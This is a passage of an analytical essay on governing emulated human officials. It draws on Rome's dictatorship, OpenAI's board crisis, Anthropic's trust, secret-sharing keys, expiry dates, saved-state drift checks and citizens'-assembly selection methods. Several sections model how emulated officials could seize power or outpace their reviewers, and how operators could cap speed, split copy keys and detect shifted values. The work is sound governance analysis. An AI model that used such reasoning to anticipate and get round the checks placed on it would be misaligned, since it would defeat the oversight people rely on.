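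The trustees would first have to hear about the danger. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that before the share sale, Anthropic had to warn the trust of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The post also says that one of the trust's four board seats was still vacant in October, after a director resigned in May. During the vacancy, the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors and the chief executive broke ties, so the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to.

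Even a determined trust might then face the kind of employee opposition that defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's employees had no formal say and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote on some matters. If Mowshowitz is right, that vote could help the founders defeat the trust. But employees who thought the founders reckless could also refuse to support a change.

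Supporters see good reasons for this design. According to Popular AI, it could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. The design also spreads the founders' power among seven people, whereas other technology companies often give control to one. At the listing in November, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. Anthropic has restricted access to a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks and has chosen not to build image generators. Those decisions are some evidence of its leaders' restraint, but they don't show what the trust could do if the leaders changed their minds.

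Critics doubt that the trust could do much. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes a former employee who did not believe the trust has "any meaningful power". The law professor Ann Lipton thinks the founders and the trust hold the real power together, so the public has to trust them to balance its interests fairly. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether anyone's authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

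The trust is intended to reduce dependence on the founders' character, but the founders also helped to choose the first trustees, who then elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### What the checks depended on

A Roman dictator's authority ended automatically when his time limit expired, without anyone having to accuse him of anything. Neither company's board has this advantage. OpenAI's directors had to gather evidence, agree among themselves and act against someone popular, and Anthropic's trustees would have to do the same. People often avoid such confrontations until it is too late, so an automatic limit is likely to work more often than a power of dismissal.

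An automatic limit on power works only if people stop obeying the leader when that power expires. A Roman farmer could go home after a campaign, but Sulla's soldiers depended on him for land. OpenAI's employees expected to gain from Altman's return. In both cases, the people who carried out orders had more to lose from enforcing the rules than from ignoring them. People who design a check should therefore consider how the staff earn their living as well as who has the votes.

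Resources mattered too. Rome's Senate could pay for another army while it controlled the money, but OpenAI's board could not replace 700 employees or Microsoft's computers. The board also had too little time, because Altman's supporters organized a rival plan over a weekend, before the directors had found a chief executive the staff would accept. A board that had prepared a successor, a public explanation and enough money to keep operating might have lasted longer.

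Outside enforcement could have made up for some of these weaknesses. No court or foreign power could have forced Sulla to obey Roman law. OpenAI now has obligations to a state attorney general, who does not need the company's money or its employees' approval. But such enforcement would help against an emulation only if the emulation's owner did not also control the state.

### One template in every branch

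Emulated officials could weaken the separation of powers even if every office stayed legally independent. Suppose each person chosen for emulation has a 10% chance of being willing to seize power, and a coup needs the executive, the legislature and the courts to cooperate. If copies of one person fill all three branches, the chance that all three are willing is 10%, compared with 0.1% (0.1³) if each branch uses copies of a different, independently chosen person.

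More templates would make things worse if any branch could seize power alone. The chance that at least one of the three is willing to do so would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Diversity therefore helps only if each branch can block the others, so no branch should control all the police, computers or saved states.

Different people or bodies would also have to choose the templates. If a single selector chose all three, and there were a 5% chance that this selector was corrupt and picked three loyalists, the chance of a coup would be about 5.1%, however different the three people seemed. A legislature could choose one template, judges another and the public a third, much as Rome's Senate called for a dictator but let a consul choose him.

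James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, thought that officials would defend the powers of their own office out of ambition. That is a reason to worry less about copies, because the system would not depend on officials being very different people. A copy who had spent years as a judge might well resent interference from a copy in the executive. This is less plausible for the short-lived copies in Shulman's scheme, who would have no time to grow attached to an office. And an argument for breaking the rules that convinced the president would probably appeal to a judge with the same mind.

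Keeping living people in some posts would provide more certain differences, provided they could keep up.

### Reviewing an official who thinks faster

If an emulation ran at five times human speed, about the fastest that is feasible according to the 2026 cost estimate, a weekly review would cover five weeks of its experience. At a thousand times human speed, the review would cover 19 years.

The table also shows how much work the reviewers would have, assuming that an emulation works the equivalent of a 40-hour week and that a living reviewer needs one hour to check ten hours of its work.

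| | Fivefold speed | Thousandfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| Experience between weekly reviews | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| Time for an official to experience a six-month term | 5 weeks | 4.4 hours |
| Experience during the four days of OpenAI's crisis | 20 days | 11 years |
| Full-time reviewers for each emulation | 0.5 | 100 |

Living people could supervise one emulation running at five times human speed without much trouble, though 1,000 copies would still need 500 reviewers. A board that took four days to respond to a crisis would face an opponent with the equivalent of 11 years to plan if the emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed.

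Laws would have to specify whether they count calendar time or the time an official experiences. An official running at a thousand times normal speed would experience 500 years in office during six calendar months. If the concern is that experience changes people, term limits should count the time the official experiences.

Emulated reviewers could work at the same speed as the officials they checked. They would need to come from different templates than the officials, and to run on their own computers so that the officials couldn't slow them down. But they might spend what felt like centuries with the officials and come to identify with them.

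A simpler remedy is to delay when emulations' decisions take effect, without slowing their thinking. An emulated official might draft an order to deploy troops or rewrite a law in seconds, but the order would take effect only after, say, three ordinary days. Living legislators would have those three days to object, however fast the official thought. But governments would most want fast officials in emergencies, when a three-day wait could be disastrous. Rome created dictators for such situations, so any exemption for emergencies would need its own strict limits.

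### Keys, expiry dates and saved states

Operators could also enforce limits in ways that were impossible with living officials. The first is a speed limit, which the chips could apply by capping how fast the emulation runs. Someone would need to inspect the chips, because an official with access to other hardware could run a faster copy there.

Several keyholders could share control of copying. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. If two holders are enough, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If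 three holders are required, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line.

Suppose each of five keyholders has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an illegal copy. If any three can approve one, the chance of abuse is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Requiring all five would reduce it to 0.001%, but one lost key or stubborn holder would then block every legitimate copy. The holders would have to be independent, unlike directors who sit on both OpenAI boards. The machines should check the holders' approvals without giving anyone the whole key, because a person who had seen it once could make more copies later.

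Expiry dates would put a time limit on an emulated official's power, which was the best feature of Rome's dictatorship. A chip could stop accepting the official's orders after a certain date unless the keyholders renewed the permission. The official should then lose authority but continue to exist, and so have less reason to resist. Somebody must also be ready to take over. Rome still had its consuls when a dictator's term ended, but a city that relied on an emulated police chief could be in trouble if the permission lapsed by accident.

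The operators could detect a change in an official's character by comparing the official with a saved state. They would start a second copy from the state the selectors approved, then give it and the serving official the same difficult cases. Two fresh copies might sometimes disagree, so the operators would first need to measure how often. If fresh copies disagreed on 5% of cases, the operators would expect about 10 disagreements in 200 cases, and 30 would be far too many to attribute to chance.

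But the official might disagree because of something learned in office. To check, the operators could give the fresh copy the same facts. If it changed its mind, experience would explain the difference; otherwise, the official's values might have shifted. Somebody other than the official should write the briefing, because the official would know how to persuade a younger version of the same mind. The method cannot detect a flaw that was already present in the approved state, since both copies would share it.

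### Who should control the tools, and whether they are fair

People could also abuse each of these tools. Whoever controlled the speed limit could slow down a judge before an important hearing, and whoever renewed permissions could let an auditor's lapse during an investigation. A government could do both legally, as Sulla obtained his dictatorship through a law. Separate institutions should therefore set speeds, renew permissions and keep saved states, and each should publish a record whenever it uses its power. An independent court should hear appeals quickly, because an emulation running at five times human speed would experience a month's wait as five months.

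The technicians who carry out these decisions need protection too. If their jobs depended on the emulation's success, they might behave like OpenAI's employees and take its side. If their jobs depended on its owner, they might ignore the keyholders. A separate budget and a guaranteed job elsewhere would make it easier for them to refuse an improper order from the emulation or its owner.

It is harder to decide whether anyone may justly do these things to a person. Officials already accept term limits and audits in exchange for power over others. A speed limit seems a comparatively mild addition, because the emulation would not feel slow, and the world would only seem to move faster. Comparing the emulation with a saved state is more serious, because the operators would create another conscious person for an interview and then have to decide what to do with that person. The serving official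 also couldn't keep a change of mind private.

The strongest justification for the restrictions is that an emulated official holds power over people who never agreed to it. That doesn't justify restricting an emulation who holds no office, so an emulated official should be able to resign, keep running at a modest speed and be free of the reviews. This would cost the public money, and a retired official with years of inside knowledge and old friends in government might still be dangerous. Societies accept the same risk with former presidents. But a former president can't make copies of himself, so the keyholders might have to keep control over copying after an emulation retires.

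## A chosen few or a representative panel: lessons from citizens' assemblies

However well the keyholders did their job, most people would live under an emulation they had no part in choosing. One response is to stop looking for an exceptional person and emulate a cross-section of the public instead. The closest existing model is the citizens' assembly, a panel of people whom organisers draw by lot, brief at length and ask for recommendations on a public question. Most assemblies feed into ordinary policymaking, though some theorists want them to replace legislatures, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*

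### Drawing lots in Ireland and Switzerland

In 2016 Ireland's government set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider abortion, climate change and three other topics. Interviewers from RED C, a market research company, knocked on doors at regular intervals in randomly chosen districts until they had filled quotas based on the census. The quotas required 51 women, 10 people aged 18 to 24, 28 people from Dublin and 6 farmers, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Recruitment of the 99 Citizen Members and Substitutes of the Citizens’ Assembly*. Nobody could apply, and RED C excluded members of parliament, journalists, market researchers and anyone who campaigned on the assembly's topics. The organisers offered no payment and acknowledged that this might favour civic-minded people.

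RED C also recruited 99 substitutes at the start, but they weren't enough. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* reports that 53 members had to be replaced, 20 of whom had agreed to take part but never came to a meeting. In all, 152 people held a seat. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018) report in *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* that only 76 people came to the first meeting and 73 to the last. They suspect that lack of payment was an important reason, since Canadian and Dutch assemblies lost far fewer people.

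The assembly's one scandal was over how replacement members were recruited. Over Christmas 2017, a recruiter filled seven seats by telephoning people suggested by friends and family. All seven voted at the January meeting on how Ireland holds referendums. After a random check exposed the recruiter's method, the Citizens' Assembly announced that it could no longer tell what the majority had wanted on four of the questions, two of which had passed with 51% and 52%. Someone trying to fill a panel of emulations with loyalists might therefore have more success corrupting a recruiter than rigging the lottery.

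Switzerland's Citizens' Assembly 2025, a research project of the universities of Zurich and Geneva, invited people by letter. *Swiss citizens' assembly wants sugar tax* (2025) reports that the Federal Statistical Office drew 22,000 residents aged 16 or over, citizens or not, and that 2,004 of them (9%) volunteered. The project's flyer, Bevölkerungsrat 2025's *Neue Impulse für Gesundheitsförderung und Prävention*, gives the number of people invited as 27,000, which would make the acceptance rate 7%. The organisers then drew 100 members at a public event in Bern, balancing age, gender, education, place of residence, political views and how often people voted. The assembly paid members up to 800 Swiss francs plus expenses for three weekends and four online evenings.

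Men, graduates and regular voters were over-represented among the volunteers, according to the Citizens' Assembly 2025's *Composition*. The draw corrected most of this, but people who seldom vote or who left education after compulsory schooling were still slightly under-represented.

### What a fair lottery can and cannot correct

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2–5% of people invited accept. Quotas make the panel resemble the public, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four that must have two of each. Both non-graduates are certain of a place, while each graduate has a 25% chance.

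Some inequality is therefore unavoidable, but older selection software produced much more than necessary. It picked members one at a time, at random from the people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Volunteers with several over-represented characteristics hardly ever got in.

Flanigan and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that plans the whole lottery in advance by assigning probabilities to panels that satisfy the quotas. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. LEXIMIN makes the lowest of these chances as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for the panel that would improve the result most, adds it, and repeats until no other panel would help.

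The researchers compared the two methods on ten real sets of volunteers. Five of them are in the table.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, older software | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest panel) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
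| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% or less | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The improvement reached many volunteers. In the median case, the older software gave 46% of them a lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN gave anyone. The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels, let each volunteer see how many panels they were on, and then picked one panel with lottery machines. People who distrusted a government's choice of templates would have good reason to demand a similar public draw.

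LEXIMIN can only be fair to people who volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, had earlier tried to compensate for refusals by estimating how likely different people are to accept and giving the reluctant ones better odds. This has a strict limit. If a person accepts an invitation with probability q and a volunteer like them gets a place with probability π, their overall chance is q × π. To give everyone the same overall chance c, the organisers need

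π = c / q.

No one's overall chance of being selected can exceed their chance of agreeing to take part, so a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance can set it no higher than the least willing person's chance of agreeing. For a few weekends of discussion, that might be 1%. A great many people would never agree to a fatal brain scan, so no lottery could give everyone an equal chance above zero.

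Balancing a panel on obvious characteristics does not guarantee balance on others either. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Micha, 2026) compared panels balanced by demographics and political alignment with simple random samples from the same pool. The balanced panels matched the pool's concern about climate change no better than the random samples did. If volunteers for emulation were unusually ambitious, a panel chosen from them with quotas for age and sex would probably be just as ambitious. To correct for this, the organisers would have to measure ambition directly, and volunteers could fake their answers, as they can on tests of honesty.

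### Whether assemblies deliberate well, and whether anyone listens

Irish members sat at tables of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator, and changed tables between weekends. They heard and questioned experts and campaigners, then talked in private. Farrell and colleagues surveyed members after every meeting. Most felt free to speak and thought others respected their views, even during the five weekends on abortion, though they were less sure that nobody dominated the discussion. The 13 members the researchers interviewed near the end were similarly positive. These opinions come from people who kept attending, so they probably make the process look better than it was, and they don't show whether the members reached good conclusions.

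The government also decided what the members discussed and for how long. Abortion got nine and a half days, climate change four and fixed-term parliaments one. By October 2018 the government had acted quickly on abortion and set up a parliamentary committee on climate change, but had not responded on the other three topics.

Ireland's vote on abortion is the usual example of the public accepting an assembly's conclusions. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's members voted to allow abortion for any reason, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But polls had shown strong support for liberalization before the assembly met, so voters may have already agreed with it.

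Two Canadian assemblies on electoral reform did worse. In British Columbia, 57.7% of voters backed the assembly's proposal in 2005, short of the 60% the government required, and only 39% did in a second referendum four years later. Ontario's assembly recommended a new system by 94 votes to 8 in 2007, but only about 37% of voters supported it. This may be partly because members had spent months studying electoral systems and most voters had not. A panel that starts out typical of the public can stop being typical as it learns, and emulations that ran faster than living people would drift from public opinion sooner.

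Swiss political scientists disagree about how much to expect from assemblies. Heimann thinks their most exciting phase is just beginning (*In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens' assemblies begins now*, 2026), while Welp argues that they cannot restore trust in politics (*Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, 2026). People may also care about different kinds of representation than organisers do. In Micha's experiments, age, sex and similar characteristics affected how well represented people felt, but political alignment mattered more.

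### The case for a few exceptional people

Many people would not want a cross-section of the public in charge. Rosco and Mazzoleni (2026), in *Wer soll in der Schweiz entscheiden?*, used a 2023 survey to sort Swiss citizens by whom they would trust with important political decisions. They found that 51.5% preferred independent experts, 29.6% preferred ordinary citizens and only 18.9% preferred elected politicians. If people feel this way even in a country famous for its referendums, a panel of randomly chosen templates could be less popular than a panel of distinguished ones.

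One argument for emulating a chosen few is competence, since an emulated official might have to handle a financial crisis or a war. Selectors can also test a few people more thoroughly. A programme with 1,000 candidates can reject 999 of them if it needs one template, but only 900 if it needs 100.

Cost matters less to this choice than it first appears. On the central 2026 estimate, running 100 emulations would cost $35 billion a year whether they were copies of one person or of 100 different people. Copying one person would save money on scanning. On the same estimate, a set of microscopes that can scan one brain a year would cost $3–4 billion. Scanning 100 people would take a century with one set, or a year with $300–400 billion worth of microscopes. Making ten copies each of ten people would be a cheaper compromise.

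Choosing the best people is hard because people disagree about who they are. Anyone looking for Ireland's wisest moral judge in 2017 would first have had to decide whether an opponent of abortion could qualify. About a third of voters would have rejected one answer and two-thirds the other. It is easier to screen people out than to identify the best, because everyone can agree that a person chosen for emulation should not be cruel or corrupt.

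The philosopher David Estlund raises a deeper objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that politics may have right answers and that some people may know them better than others, but he denies that this gives them authority over the rest: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat but has no right to force-feed them. Estlund argues that rulers need a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will dispute any list of who is wise. He adds that a group chosen for its education might share some unidentified bias that would cancel out its advantage in knowledge. Choosing templates by their scores on a character test would carry the same risk.

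Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), replies that people have a right to competent decisions from those who rule them, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. This demand is reasonable, but the jury is a slightly awkward example for a defender of rule by the knowledgeable, because courts generally draw jurors by lot and remove the unfit rather than seek out the wisest people. Templates could be chosen in the same way.

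Consent is a problem for both approaches, because people have not agreed to be ruled by either an emulated philosopher or 100 strangers chosen by lottery, and they could not vote the strangers out. Estlund does not think a fair procedure is enough, since tossing a coin is also fair. Ireland's assembly avoided the problem because it only made recommendations, and voters had the final say on abortion. A panel of emulations would have a much better claim to legitimacy if living people could reject its decisions in a referendum and vote periodically on whether to keep it.

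### How many dangerous people a panel can hold

Suppose 1% of people would be dangerous with great power. A single template drawn at random has a 1% chance of being dangerous, but a random panel of 100 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of including at least one such person. The chance that a panel includes at least m of them, when a share b of the public is dangerous, is the sum of

C(100, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ

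for every j from m to 100, where C(100, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from 100. The table shows this chance for two values of b.

| Members who must cooperate to do harm | 1% of people dangerous | 5% of people dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 56% |
| 10 | Less than 1 in 10 million | 3% |
| 51 (a majority) | Practically zero | Practically zero |

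Using more people is safer only if none of them can act alone, as with separate branches of government. With a base rate of 1%, five members would have to agree for the panel to be safer than one random template, and with 5%, ten would.

Control of the members' brain files matters as much as their votes. If the owner of the files could run any member's emulation outside the panel, they could search through 100 people for the one most willing to help with a coup, and a larger panel would give them more people to choose from. The rule against acting alone therefore has to apply to copies of members too.

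Majority voting protects the public only if power would not corrupt most people. If it would corrupt 40% of people, a random panel would have a corrupt majority about 1.7% of the time. If it would corrupt 60%, the panel would have one about 97% of the time, compared with a 60% risk for a single template. Requiring a two-thirds majority would reduce the 97% risk to about 9%, but would also let a minority block good decisions. The selfish leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment took only a few dollars, but they were common enough that nobody should assume dangerous people are always rare.

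The calculation also treats members' failings as unrelated. This is more plausible for a panel than for copies of one person, who share the same flaws, but panel members would still have some interests in common. All 100 might be tempted to vote themselves more computing time or a longer term, including those who would never plot to seize power.

### Filling the seats when the scan is fatal

A panel of 100 volunteers for a fatal scan would be hard to fill. If one person in 100,000 accepted, the organisers would have to invite ten million people, even without quotas. Ireland's quotas required ten members aged 18 to 24. Most volunteers would probably be terminally ill, so it would be very hard to find ten that young who also came from the right regions and social classes.

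People who think uploading is suicide or a sin would refuse every invitation, so the panel would include nobody with that objection to its existence, even though much of the public might share it. Generous payment helped the Swiss organisers recruit reluctant people, or at least did no harm, but paying the poor to die in order to fill a quota would be indefensible.

*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose substitutes in advance for members who drop out. If an emulated member resigned, organizers might be tempted to restart that member from an earlier saved state, which would keep the panel balanced but override the member's decision to leave.

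Living people could take most of the seats instead. An ordinary citizens' assembly could choose a few templates, set limits on what their emulations may do and decide each year whether to renew their authority. Its members would not have to die, and its organisers could draw a new group after each term. The members would be slower than the emulations, so important orders would have to wait for them.

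### Minorities, future people and the rest of the world

Chance determines whether a random panel includes members of small groups, just as it determines whether the panel includes dangerous people. A panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the public. Quotas can guarantee such a group a seat, but there are far more small groups than seats, and the other 99 members could outvote its representative every time. A minority therefore needs both a seat and rights that the panel cannot take away.

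Rotating the membership makes small groups more likely to be represented at some point. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines a series of panels under three requirements: everyone has the same chance of serving at some point, each panel is representative, and so are all the panels taken together. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no member on one random panel of 100, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having none on ten such panels in turn. But emulated members would not age or die, so someone would have to make them leave, and each new panel would need another 100 scans.

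The problem is harder for the whole world. The Global Citizens' Assembly, which met online from January to March 2026, had 105 members, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). An algorithm picked points on the map according to population, with slightly more in regions threatened by climate change. Local organisations then looked for participants there. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, each member stood for roughly 78 million. Only about 20 countries have that many people, so most countries could not expect a seat.

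Future people cannot be selected by lottery, although a permanent regime of emulations would affect them most. A panel could ask some members to argue on their behalf, but those members would be guessing what future people want and would never have to answer to them. It would be safer to limit what any panel can make irreversible, so that people born later can choose for themselves.

Some proposals try to include more people without giving them seats in an assembly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would start from everyone alive, including infants and people who would never volunteer. Future people and animals would count only as far as living people, after better reflection, cared about them. This would include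 more people than any assembly can, but nobody knows how to work out what billions of people would want under such conditions. Whoever did the calculation would have great power, because nobody could check the result against their own opinion.

A moral parliament gives its seats to moral views. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the idea for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If a panel of 100 gave seats to moral views in proportion to their public support, instead of to individuals, a view held by 1% of the public would be guaranteed a seat. Its delegate could give way on most questions in return for support on the few that mattered most to the people who held that view. Delegates for theories that give equal weight to future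 people or animals would also represent their interests. But someone has to decide how to divide people's opinions into theories and how many seats each should get, and a small change in the categories could shift the majority.

### Equal seats, unequal copies

Even a perfectly representative panel could become unrepresentative if some members were copied more than others. Suppose one of 100 members existed as 1,000 copies, each with a vote, while the other 99 members had one vote each. That one member's copies would hold 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91%.

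Giving each template one vote, however many copies it has, would prevent this. But copies who had lived apart for ten years might disagree on nearly everything, and it would be hard to explain to a thousand different people why they must share one vote. The alternative is to allow each member the same number of copies. Ten each, for example, would keep the balance between templates and give every copy a vote, but would cost ten times as much to run as one each.

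Members with equal votes on the panel could still have unequal influence outside it. Hanson expects employers to copy the most productive people far more than everyone else. If companies could hire copies of panel members, a talented engineer might soon have thousands of copies running banks and ministries, while a retired farmer had none. The keyholders could forbid any use of members' files outside the panel, but this would deprive members of a chance to earn money for their upkeep.

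They would need to equalize speed as well. A member who ran five times as fast as the others could read five times as much before each meeting and draft the panel's decisions while everyone else was still reading the briefing papers.
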